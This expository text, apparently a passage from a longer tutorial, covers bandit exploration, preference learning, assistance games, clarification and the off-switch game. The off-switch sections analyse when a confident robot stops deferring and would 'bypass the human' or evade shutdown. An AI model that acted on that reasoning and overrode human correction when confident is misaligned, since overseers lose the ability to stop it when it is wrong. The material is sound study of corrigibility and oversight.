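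Ellis and Huang count a prediction as correct if it matches what the participant later chose. This is reasonable for lotteries, but it treats any mistake in the later choices as a preference, so an agent that reproduces the participant's mistakes scores higher. In Alice's case, the agent that orders cake would score higher on the same test. The experiment shows that choices predict further choices slightly better than instructions do, but not which of the two better conveys what people would want on reflection.

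### Users who know that the algorithm is learning

A user who understands that an algorithm learns from their behaviour may try to steer it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users for whom this is difficult. They decide deliberately whether to start on an item, but impulse determines how long they stay. For example, someone who wants calm music while working may also love a singer whose songs distract them. Once the singer's songs come on, this person listens for a long time, so an algorithm that maximises listening time has good reason to play more of them.

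The user can change this only by refusing. Suppose the singer holds their attention for 20 minutes and calm music for 10. To make calm music the better choice for the algorithm, they have to turn the singer down more than half the time. Suppose also that the singer's songs are worth 8 to them and calm music 10, and that so many other users prefer the singer that the algorithm recommends the songs by default. Refusing the songs costs 8 now and gains 2 in each later interaction, so it pays only if the user looks more than five interactions ahead, counting the present one. In general, the required horizon is

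$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

where r_b is the reward of the item the user really prefers and r_a that of the tempting one. The closer the two are in value, the more foresight the user needs. A user with a shorter horizon accepts the tempting item every time, and the algorithm sees nothing to correct.

Shirali shows that a signal that takes a little effort to send can reduce this burden. Suppose the platform adds a button for showing disinterest, and the effort of pressing it lowers the user's reward by 1. The user can then press the button and still accept the songs about half the time, earning 4 − 1 = 3 in the first interaction instead of 0. The required horizon falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. The model assumes that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real platform.

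Strategic behaviour also affects what a platform can learn from its data. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, give the example of a Facebook user who finds a post interesting but doesn't click on it, for fear of seeing too many similar posts. They also cite a lab experiment in which over half of users said they consciously strategise on online platforms. In their model, strategising can help a platform in the short term if its interests are close enough to the user's, because the user supplies cues the platform would otherwise miss.

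The missing click was a response to one particular algorithm, and the same user might have clicked under a different one. Data from strategic users can therefore mislead a developer who uses it for another purpose, such as training a new system or predicting the effect of a change. A platform could switch to a signal that users don't know about, such as how long they pause on each post, but users may change how they scroll once they find out. Cen and colleagues recommend designing algorithms that give users no reason to strategise and guarantee them some minimum benefit, so that a click or a skip again depends on the content and not on how the user expects the algorithm to react.

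## When is it worth giving up reward now in order to learn?

The reply-style calculation compared one trial of the new style with none. An agent that can keep trying an option also has to decide when to give up on it. Economists often study this decision with the exponential bandit, a model simple enough to solve exactly. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) analyses the model mainly for groups of players, but its solution also covers an agent acting alone.

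### When to give up on a risky option

The agent divides its time between a safe arm and a risky arm. The safe arm pays s per unit of time. The risky arm is either good or bad, and its type never changes. It pays nothing if it is bad, and lump sums at random times if it is good. These lump sums arrive at an average rate of λ per unit of time and average g per unit of time in total, where g is greater than s. For example, an oil company can drill in an established field or at a new site that may be barren. The first discovery at the new site proves that it is worth drilling.

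Let p be the agent's belief that the risky arm is good. While the agent uses the arm without success, Bayes' rule lowers p at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\lambda\, p(1-p)$$

A success raises p to 1, where it stays.

A greedy agent compares the risky arm's expected payoff, gp, with s, so it stops when its belief falls to s/g. A forward-looking agent also considers what a success would be worth later. Suppose it is about to give up and considers using the risky arm for one more short interval dt. It gives up s dt and expects gp dt in return, so the interval costs (s − gp) dt. The chance of a success in that interval is pλ dt, and a success would raise the agent's income from s to g permanently. If the agent discounts future payoffs at rate r, a permanent increase of g − s is worth (g − s)/r today. At the cutoff belief p*, the cost equals the expected gain:

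$$s - gp^* = \frac{\lambda p^*(g-s)}{r}$$

Writing μ for r/λ and solving for p* gives

$$p^* = \frac{\mu s}{\mu g + g - s}$$

This derivation looks only one step ahead. That was not enough in the reply-style example, but it gives the exact answer here, because one success settles the question and without a success the belief only falls. An agent that would reject one more interval now would therefore also reject it later.

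If s = 1, g = 2 and μ = 1, the greedy agent stops using the risky arm when its belief that the arm is good falls to 1/2, and the forward-looking agent stops at 1/3. At 1/3, the risky arm yields only 2/3 on average, compared with 1 from the safe arm, but the chance of a permanent improvement makes up for the difference.

The ratio μ is high when the agent is impatient or successes are rare. The table shows its effect for an agent that starts with a belief of 1/2, with s = 1 and g = 2. Times are in units of 1/λ, the average wait for a payoff from a good arm.

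| μ | Cutoff belief | Time before giving up | Chance of abandoning a good arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 2.4 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 1% |

### Why an optimal agent can settle on the worse option

When μ is 1, the agent gives up on the risky arm after going without a success for 0.69 times a good arm's average wait. A good arm has a 50% chance of producing no success in that time. If that happens, the agent abandons it and never returns, because playing the safe arm provides no information about the risky one.

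The forward-looking strategy is optimal on average over the agent's initial beliefs, though other designs can do better in particular cases, as *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) points out. The forward-looking agent expects a payoff of 1.125 per unit of time. The greedy agent expects 1, as does an agent that never gives up, and an agent that knew the arm's type in advance would expect 1.5. Learning therefore captures a quarter of the gain from knowing the type, and trying to capture more would lower the expected payoff.

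Economists call this outcome incomplete learning. In 1974, Michael Rothschild studied a seller who can choose from a finite set of prices and doesn't know how demand depends on them. According to Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi's *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (2010), he found that even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never learn the truth. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) shows that, for a bandit with one safe and one risky arm, the agent's beliefs converge to the truth only if it spends unlimited time on the risky arm.

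Having more options doesn't always help an agent learn. Harrison and colleagues study a seller who can choose any price in a range and knows that one of two demand curves is correct. In one of their examples, the probability that a customer buys at price x is either 1.4 − 0.9x or 0.8 − 0.3x. Both curves give a probability of 0.5 at a price of 1, so the customer's decision at that price provides no evidence about which curve is correct. If the seller assigns a probability of 2/3 to the second curve, a price of 1 maximises expected revenue from the next customer, so a greedy seller charges 1 forever. The best price is about 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second, so the seller permanently loses about 8% of the possible revenue if the first is correct, or 6% if the second is.

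Harrison and colleagues show that a greedy seller's prices can also converge to such an uninformative price from other starting beliefs. Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that even an optimal seller can get stuck at such a price if it discounts the future. But if the seller keeps every price far enough from the uninformative one, its beliefs converge to the truth exponentially fast. Harrison and colleagues also construct two modified greedy policies whose total expected loss stays below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive.

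Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991), in *Optimal Learning by Experimentation*, find that whether an agent eventually reaches the highest possible payoff depends on local properties of the payoff function, such as its smoothness. One reason smoothness can matter is that a seller who changes a price slightly may lose little revenue and still learn whether revenue rises or falls with price near that point. An agent choosing between two unrelated arms has no comparable way to learn while giving up little reward.

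The kind of evidence also matters. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) compares the exponential bandit with a "bad news" version, in which a bad arm occasionally causes a costly breakdown and a good arm never does. The agent grows more optimistic the longer it goes without a breakdown, so an agent that starts above its cutoff continues until a breakdown occurs and never abandons a good arm. An agent that starts below the cutoff never tries the arm. In both versions, the cutoff for an agent acting alone is below the greedy cutoff.

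### The Gittins index

With several risky arms, an agent has to decide which to try as well as when to stop. Planning for every combination of beliefs quickly becomes impractical. In the 1970s, the statistician John Gittins found that an agent can often evaluate each arm separately. The Gittins index of an arm is the safe payoff that would make the agent indifferent between trying that arm and taking the safe payoff from then on. In the exponential bandit, solving the cutoff formula for s gives

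$$G(p) = \frac{(1+\mu)\,p\,g}{\mu + p}$$

With p = 1/2, g = 2 and μ = 1, the index is 1.33, although the arm's expected payoff is 1. The extra 0.33 comes from being able to learn and then choose again. It shrinks toward zero as the agent becomes more impatient, and the index approaches g, the payoff of a good arm, as the agent becomes more patient.

Always choosing the arm with the highest index is optimal, by the index theorem. Suppose the agent can also try another arm that has the same λ and would pay 4.5 on average if good, but has only a 0.2 chance of being good. Its expected payoff is 0.9, below the first arm's 1, but its index is 1.5, so the agent should try it first. If it has no success, the agent should continue until its belief that the new arm is good falls to about 0.17, where both arms have an index of 1.33, and then divide its time between them.

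*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) uses a search problem to show how planning further ahead differs from looking only one step ahead. An agent has already found a reward of 10 and can open one or both of two boxes, giving up 1 for each. Box A contains 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. Box B contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. The agent can keep only one reward. If it could open only one box, A would be better, with an expected total of 11 compared with 10.6 for B. But it can open the second box if the first is empty, so starting with B is better, with an expected total of 11.4 compared with 11.3 for starting with A.

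The agent can use indices to find the right order without comparing whole plans. A box's index is the reward in hand at which opening the box would just break even. The index is 12 for A, because a half chance of gaining 2 equals the cost of 1, and 13 for B. The gain from using the index is small here, but Scully and Terenin note that it can be arbitrarily large in other search problems.

The theorem requires the arms to be independent and to stay as they are while the agent uses another one. It also requires the agent to know the probabilities that govern how its beliefs will change. The theorem fails in several common situations:

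- **Related options.** Trying one option changes the value of others like it.
- **Preferences that change over time.** An arm the agent isn't using may get better or worse.
- **A fixed deadline.** The time left to benefit from learning shrinks for every arm, whichever one the agent uses.
- **Optional inspection.** The agent may be able to accept an option without inspecting it first, so it has to choose how to use each option as well as which one.

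Scully and Terenin argue that comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one is often still a good approach in such cases. They give examples where the index is no longer optimal but still performs well, including finding the best settings for an expensive system.

### Practical rules for exploring

The index also depends on a discount rate and prior beliefs, which an agent may have little basis for choosing. Much of the work on bandits in computer science is therefore about strategies that instead keep regret low over a long period, whatever the arms' true averages are.

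An **explore-then-commit** agent tries every arm m times, then uses the one with the highest average for all remaining rounds. Suppose two arms succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and there are 10,000 rounds. With 30 trials of each arm, the agent commits to the worse one about 22% of the time, and its expected regret is about 220 successes. With 400 trials of each, it rarely chooses the worse arm, and its expected regret falls to about 42. With 3,000 trials of each, expected regret rises to about 300, almost all of it from the trials themselves.

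The best number of trials depends on the number of rounds and on the gap between the arms, which the agent is trying to learn. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that without knowing the gap, the agent can only guarantee regret that grows like T^(2/3). Successive elimination improves on this by dropping an arm once the evidence shows it is inferior and continuing to test the rest. According to *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022), its regret is still larger than that of the two rules below by a constant factor. Its standard version also requires the number of rounds in advance.

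**Upper confidence bounds.** The agent gives each arm a score and chooses the arm with the highest. In a common version, the score of an arm with average reward x̄ after n trials, in round t, is

$$\bar{x} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

The second term is large for actions the agent has rarely tried. In an example from Russo and colleagues, three actions have succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, 400 of 1,000 and 2 of 5. Their scores are about 0.72, 0.52 and 2.14, so the agent tries the third action next. That action's score is higher than any possible success rate because the agent can learn so little from five trials.

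This works because an agent that picks a high-scoring arm earns a high reward if the arm really is good, and if it isn't, each further trial shrinks the second term until the agent moves on. With this formula, an arm whose average is Δ below the best one's keeps the highest score for at most about 8 ln T/Δ² trials, unless the estimates are unusually far off. The rule doesn't require prior beliefs, but it assumes that each arm's average stays the same, that the noise is independent across trials, and that rewards lie in a known range, here between 0 and 1.

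In **Thompson sampling**, the agent draws a random success rate for each action from its current beliefs, chooses the action with the highest draw, and updates its beliefs after seeing the outcome. In the same example, the last action has about an 18% chance of being the best, so the agent tries it about 18% of the time. If the action keeps failing, high draws become rarer and the agent stops choosing it. Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, first proved that the rule's expected regret grows only with the logarithm of time. The agent needs a model of how outcomes arise and prior beliefs that don't rule out the true success rates.

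All three rules assume that the agent observes the reward. An agent that sees only outcomes, as in Jeon and Van Roy's model, would need a way to learn what those outcomes are worth before it could apply the rules.

### The minimum cost of learning

In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a limit on how well any such rule can do. It applies to rules whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T, whatever the arms' averages. When each reward is 1 or 0, a rule of this kind must try an inferior arm with success rate q about

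$$\frac{\ln T}{q\ln\frac{q}{q^*} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q^*}}$$

times or more over a long period, where q* is the success rate of the best arm. The denominator measures how easily data can distinguish the two rates. As *bandit theory part i* (2016) notes, the resulting regret is roughly ln T/Δ for each inferior arm.

The logarithm comes from the need to avoid wrongly abandoning a good arm, which may lose the agent reward in nearly all of the T rounds. The agent therefore has to reduce the chance of this mistake to about 1/T. The chance that a good arm has produced data as poor as the inferior arm's typical results falls exponentially with the number of trials, so the agent needs a number of trials proportional to ln T.

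For success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the formula gives about 450 trials of the worse arm over 10,000 rounds, a loss of about 45 successes. Each tenfold increase in the number of rounds adds about 113 trials and 11 lost successes. The explore-then-commit agent with 400 trials lost slightly less, only because 400 trials happened to suit a gap of 0.1 between the success rates. With a much smaller gap, the same agent would often commit to the wrong arm. Foster and Rakhlin also credit Lai and Robbins with the idea behind upper confidence bounds, and note that a refinement called KL-UCB matches Lai and Robbins's limit exactly.

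The limit is consistent with the result that an optimal agent can stop exploring for good, because the two weigh the distant future differently. An agent that discounts gives little weight to losses far in the future, so it can reasonably accept a small chance of being wrong forever. Regret counts a loss in round 1,000,000 as much as one in round 1, so an agent minimizing regret has to keep exploring, though less and less often. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* makes the same distinction, noting that incomplete learning under the Gittins rule is a result about discounted problems and that F. P. Kelly proved in 1981 that the undiscounted version of the rule learns completely.

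The limit also doesn't apply to every learning problem. The seller in Harrison and colleagues' model can keep its total loss below a fixed amount because the best price under either demand curve also provides evidence about which curve is correct. In an ordinary bandit, using the best arm reveals nothing about the others, so the agent has to give up reward by trying them.

### When there is little reason to explore

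An agent with little time left has little use for what it learns. If the exponential bandit ends after a further time τ and the agent doesn't discount, the same one-step argument gives a cutoff of

$$p^*(\tau) = \frac{s}{g + \lambda(g-s)\tau}$$

With s = 1 and g = 2, the cutoff is 0.14 when the time left is five times the average wait, 0.33 when it equals the average wait, and 0.48 when it is a tenth of the average wait. At the deadline, the cutoff equals the greedy cutoff of 0.5. Experiments are therefore most valuable early on.

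Heavy discounting has the same effect. Replacing τ with 1/r in the formula above gives the discounted version, so discounting at rate r is like always having 1/r units of time left. The discount rate can also represent the chance that the user leaves. An assistant whose users usually leave after one or two questions has little reason to experiment on each user for that user's benefit, though what it learns may still help other users.

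Differences between users can make deliberate exploration unnecessary. Suppose an assistant knows how experienced each user is and is learning how experience affects satisfaction with short and long replies. If long replies look best for beginners and short ones for experts, it will collect evidence about both styles without ever choosing one that looks worse. This works only if the users differ enough. *A Note on Performance Limitations in Bandit Problems with Side Information* proves that when such information about users doesn't vary enough, no policy can do better than the best possible in an ordinary bandit without it. The assistant must also expect each style to be best for some users, because it will never send a style it believes is worse for everyone, however varied its users are.

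### When a mistake can't be undone

Exploring is hardest to justify when a single trial could do permanent harm. The usual regret guarantees assume that a bad choice loses a limited amount of reward in that round and leaves the agent free to choose differently in the next. An agent that deletes a user's only copy of a file, or sends their savings to a fraudster, can't try again under the same conditions.

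No rule can guarantee low regret in this case without further information. Suppose an untried action is either better than the usual one in every round or destroys all future reward the first time it is used, and the agent can't tell which without trying it. If the agent never tries the action, it loses some reward every round if the action was good, and if it does try it, it loses all later reward if the action was destructive. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two cases. Upper confidence bound rules are especially dangerous here because they give an untried action the highest score.

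An agent that assigns sensible probabilities to both possibilities can still decide how much risk to take. In the exponential bandit, suppose that a bad risky arm can also cause ruin, after which neither arm ever pays anything again. Let ruin arrive at a rate of δ per unit of time, with δ less than λ, and write d for δ/λ. The cost of one more interval now includes the chance of losing all future income from the safe arm. The cutoff becomes

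$$p^* = \frac{(\mu + d)\,s}{\mu g + g - s + d s}$$

With s = 1, g = 2, μ = 1 and d = 1/2, the possibility of ruin raises the cutoff from 0.33 to 0.43. The effect is much larger for a patient agent. When μ is 0.01, the cutoff without ruin is 0.01, so the agent gives up only when it is almost certain that the arm is bad. With ruin, the cutoff is 0.34, and it never falls below 1/3 however patient the agent is, because a more patient agent has more to gain from a success but also more to lose from ruin.

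This calculation depends on the agent's estimate of how likely ruin is, which the agent can't safely test by trial and error. The agent may do better to make the experiment reversible first. An assistant that backs up a user's files before trying a new way of organising them can undo a mistake, so the usual reasons to explore apply again.

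## When should an assistant ask, act or defer?

An assistant can try an action and watch the user's reaction, ask the user what they want, or show them a plan and let them decide. The last two options take up the user's time, and neither helps much if the user's answer is unreliable. Researchers often study this choice as an assistance game, in which a human and an AI share one reward function that only the human knows at the start.

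### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game between a human and an assistant. The game starts with a random draw of a parameter θ, which determines what the human wants. The human sees θ, but the assistant knows only how likely each value is. In each round, both observe the state of the world s, the human takes an action a^H and the assistant takes an action a^R. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), and see what the other did. They aim to maximise the expected sum of these rewards over the whole game.

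An assistant can share a human's reward function without acquiring the human's tastes. If the human wants coffee in the morning, the assistant does well when the human gets coffee, and doesn't need any itself.

The assistant treats each human action as evidence about θ and updates its belief by Bayes' rule, weighting each value of θ by how likely a human with that value would have been to take that action.

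Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the assistant can play optimally while remembering only this belief and the current state. The game therefore reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker with incomplete information. Such problems are often too large to solve exactly.

The human also has a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, a human makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes many more. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, a human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that expects the human to work this way will infer from the two paperclips a general preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of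 each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 and the robot's output is worth 3.2 more. An algorithm that assumes the human always takes the best immediate action would misinterpret such a demonstration.

### Which questions are worth asking

A developer could instead have the assistant learn the reward function first and then optimise it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this as a special case of the game, with a learning phase followed by a deployment phase in which the assistant acts alone. The assistant learns nothing more about θ during deployment, so its best policy is to maximise the average reward under its final belief, and its remaining uncertainty has no other effect on what it does.

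An assistant that plans over the whole game can learn and act in any order, so it can wait to ask a question until the answer matters. Suppose it is ordering lunch and thinks there is a 10% chance that the user can't digest dairy. A lasagne is worth 10 if the user can digest dairy and −40 if not, while a salad is worth 4 either way. Without asking, the assistant would order the lasagne, with an expected value of 5. If it asks about dairy first, the expected value rises to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, so the question is worth up to 4.4.

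If the restaurant sells only still water, the question about water has no value, but it would reduce the assistant's uncertainty by 1 bit, compared with 0.47 for the question about dairy. An assistant that tries to learn the user's preferences as fast as possible would ask about water first. An assistant that plans for reward asks only about dairy, and if the lasagne has sold out, it asks nothing. In general, if asking has any drawback, an assistant that plans for reward asks a question only if some answer could change what it does, now or later.

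Rohin Shah and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2020. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) credits them with showing that an assistant in this kind of game can satisfy human preferences better than traditional reward-learning algorithms can.

### Asking first or waiting for a correction

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to language models. Its method, REVOIR, has a language model propose several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates how a user with each intention would answer a question, and estimates how much better the assistant's next action would be after each answer. The assistant asks the question when the expected result of asking, minus a penalty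 for the user's effort in reading and answering, is better than the expected result of acting immediately.

The method also counts a user's correction as information. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A correct response is worth 1, and having the user answer a question or make a correction subtracts 0.1. Asking first yields 0.9. If the assistant gets only one attempt, acting on the more likely meaning yields 0.7, so it should ask. But if the user can correct a wrong response, acting yields 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, because the user has to step in only 30% of the time. If a correction subtracted 0.5 instead, acting would yield 0.85, and the assistant should ask first.

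Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. When the first answer was final, two methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty gave answers similar in quality to REVOIR's, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. In a test with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR was the only method that needed less clarification in total when users could correct its answers. Models that only reasoned before responding asked few questions. GPT-5.4-mini asked even fewer at higher reasoning settings, with little consistent improvement in its answers.

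In a second test, an assistant had to cook meals in a simulated kitchen while respecting preferences such as using non-dairy milk. With examples of other users' preferences to draw on, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions in this task satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked, so its advantage must come partly from how it used the answers.

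The simulated users always answered questions, but real users may not. In 72 of 89 cases, human annotators agreed with the simulator's decision to accept or reject an answer. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only when combined with another.

### The off-switch game

An assistant that already has a plan can ask the user to approve it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this case to find out when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot can carry out its plan immediately, switch itself off, or tell the human about the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets the plan go ahead or switches the robot off. Switching off is worth 0, and the plan is worth some amount U. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), U is drawn at random from a distribution that both players know,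 but only the human sees its value.

Suppose a robot's plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A human with perfect judgement would allow the plan only if it was good, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 4 more than acting immediately.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision 40% of the time, whether the plan is good or bad. They approve a good plan with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.4, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 2, the same as acting immediately. With a higher error rate, the robot would do better to bypass the human.

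In general, let π(U) be the probability that the human lets a plan worth U go ahead. The robot's incentive to defer is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

The first term is the value of deferring, and the second is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is higher. If the plan has a positive expected value, Δ equals the expected harm avoided when the human stops bad plans, minus the expected benefit lost when they stop good ones. In the example, with an error rate of ε, this is 4(1 − ε) − 6ε, or 4 − 10ε.

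If the human judges perfectly, Δ is never negative, for the same reason the value of information is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The incentive to defer comes from the link between the human's decision and the plan's value. If lightning were equally likely to switch the robot off whatever the plan was worth, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

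A fixed error rate is probably too pessimistic when a lot is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who follows the noisy-choice formula and so makes fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher. If such a human errs 40% of the time when the plan is worth plus or minus 10, they err less than 2% of the time when it is worth plus or minus 100. But some people can't judge a plan however much is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler, who shouldn't be offered an off switch for the self-driving car taking them to preschool.

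The formula also takes the human's information as given, so it leaves out assistants that interfere with what the human sees.

### Proposals that users can't evaluate

A user's ability to judge a plan also depends on the plan. A programmer may be able to check a ten-line change but not a rewrite of the whole program, even if the rewrite is better. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model a user who accepts a proposal with probability

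$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-\kappa\,[\Delta V - \rho\, g(d)]\big)}$$

Here ΔV is how much the proposal would improve things for the user, d is how far it departs from the current version, and g(d) is the burden of checking it. The number ρ measures how strongly that burden counts against the proposal for this user, and κ measures how consistently the user responds. A rejection can therefore mean that the user disliked the proposal or that they couldn't evaluate it, so an assistant that always takes rejection as dislike will learn the wrong preferences.

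An assistant doesn't always learn the most from the proposals that users are most likely to accept. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a proposal at distance d improves things by d but has a checking penalty of d²/2. The user is most likely to accept a proposal at a distance of 1, with a probability of 62%. An assistant that wants to learn ρ should instead propose something at a distance of about 3, which the user will accept only about 17% of the time. By a standard statistical measure, the user's response to that proposal carries about fifty times as much information about ρ as the response at a distance of 1. The assistant learns little from very small changes, because they are easy for everyone to check, or from very large ones, because almost everyone rejects them. Zhu and colleagues prove that under fairly general conditions, the most informative distance is one at which the user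 is more likely to reject the proposal than accept it.

To account for this, Zhu and colleagues built a planner that looks two proposals ahead and considers what it would learn from each response. In simulations, it did better than planners that looked only one step ahead or ignored the difficulty of evaluation, as long as this difficulty was the main obstacle. They did not test it with real users, who might stop reading proposals after rejecting several in a row.

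In the off-switch game, the human makes more errors when a plan is hard to evaluate, which makes deferring less valuable. An assistant may be able to restore some of that value by dividing the plan into smaller parts that the user can check.

### What happens when the assistant becomes confident?

A common objection to relying on uncertainty for safety is that the assistant has less incentive to defer as it learns. The table shows this for a plan worth either +10 or −10.

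| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deferring stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

With these payoffs, the robot defers only if the human's chance of being wrong is lower than the robot's estimate of its own. If the robot is 99% confident, the human must be wrong less than 1% of the time, and few humans would meet that standard. The robot has even less reason to defer if consulting the human reduces the payoff. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that, in this case, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even if the human is perfectly rational.

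It is reasonable for the incentive to defer to fade if the assistant's confidence is well founded. At a true probability of 0.99, acting alone loses only 0.1 compared with deferring to a perfect judge, and an assistant that kept asking would be a nuisance. However, people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the assistant is confident and wrong, and in those cases its own calculation gives it no reason to defer.

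Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an assistant can know exactly what a human wants and still lack information about the world. For example, a delivery robot may know that its user wants the fastest route but not that a bridge has closed. The robot has a reason to let the user stop it, but only if it recognises that it may be missing something.

How an assistant estimates preferences can affect whether it defers. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a hidden preference from 30 noisy comparisons and then chose whether to act, do nothing or defer. The robot never deferred when it used only a single best estimate of the preference, as an ordinary neural network would. It sometimes deferred when it used any of three methods that tracked uncertainty, and which of the three it used made little difference. But a robot with the wrong model of human behaviour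 could still become confident in a false conclusion, even if it carefully tracked uncertainty within that model.

Benavoli and colleagues also propose a rule that doesn't depend on uncertainty. The robot would first identify which options comply with a shutdown instruction, then choose among those by how well they accomplish the task. No benefit to the task could then justify evading shutdown. They acknowledge that a robot would find this priority hard to learn from preference data, so developers would probably have to build it in. The rule also applies when the person giving the instruction is mistaken, so developers would still have to decide who may give it, presumably excluding people like the toddler in the car.

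### Correcting a confident assistant in one step

Sometimes a confident assistant can't be corrected because of how it interprets what people do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a robot and a human who are building a shape from four blocks and have already stacked two. The human wants either a wide shape, with both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall one, with one block on top and one at the side. The human places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

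Suppose the robot assumes that the human places blocks as if working alone, and starts with a belief of 0.2 that the human wants the wide shape. A human who wants the wide shape must place their block at the side. For one who wants the tall shape, the side and the top are equally good. A block at the side therefore raises the robot's belief in the wide shape only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 1/3. The robot still believes the tall shape is more likely, so it completes that shape by placing its block on top. If the human places their block on top, the robot completes the tall shape by placing its block at the side. A human who wants the wide shape therefore cannot get it, and this holds for any starting belief below 1/3, however rational the robot assumes the human to be.

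Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that expects the human to choose actions partly for what they communicate. A human who wanted the tall shape would place their block on top, because that makes the goal clear without reducing the reward, so a human who places it at the side must want the wide shape. If the human does reason this way, the robot can infer the goal from a single action, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal strategy for the whole game if every goal has its own distinguishing action and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. Computing the strategy takes about as long as planning for a robot that already knows the goal.

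The result depends on people reasoning as the robot expects. Suppose the initial belief of 0.2 is accurate, but people place blocks without thinking about what they signal. Those who want the tall shape will then place their block at the side half the time, and the robot will wrongly build the wide one. It will build the right shape 60% of the time, compared with 80% for a robot that assumes people act as if alone. If people do signal, the first robot will be right 100% of the time and the second still 80%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond that their robot is more responsive even when its model of the human is inaccurate, so people have more control over what it does. However, this control is useful only to people who learn how the robot interprets their actions.

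An assistant could also try to help without inferring a goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains assistants to increase how much a person's actions affect what happens later. For example, the assistant might move an obstacle out of someone's way without knowing where they are going. The paper proves that if the person is equally likely to want to reach any state, this approach guarantees them some minimum average reward over a long enough period. Real goals are rarely spread so evenly, and an assistant trained this way may work to keep open options that the person doesn't care about.

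### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

So far, each player has known, or at least had a model of, how the other behaves. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a human and an assistant who have to work out a common way of communicating over T rounds. In each round, the human sees their current preference and acts, and the assistant sees the action and responds. Both then see the reward. The preference can change every round, but not in response to the players' actions.

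Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure performance by assistance regret, which compares the total reward the human and assistant earn with what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned in hindsight. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of strategies, so the players can't try them all. They give efficient algorithms for both players, who together earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best pair's reward, minus a shortfall that grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4). The human's algorithm rarely changes strategy, which gives the assistant time to adapt after each change.

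If the players agree in advance on a code that lets the human announce a new strategy through a sequence of actions, the shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Halving the average shortfall per round then takes about four times as many rounds, compared with sixteen times without the code. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction above 63% in every such game, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Particular games may be much easier.

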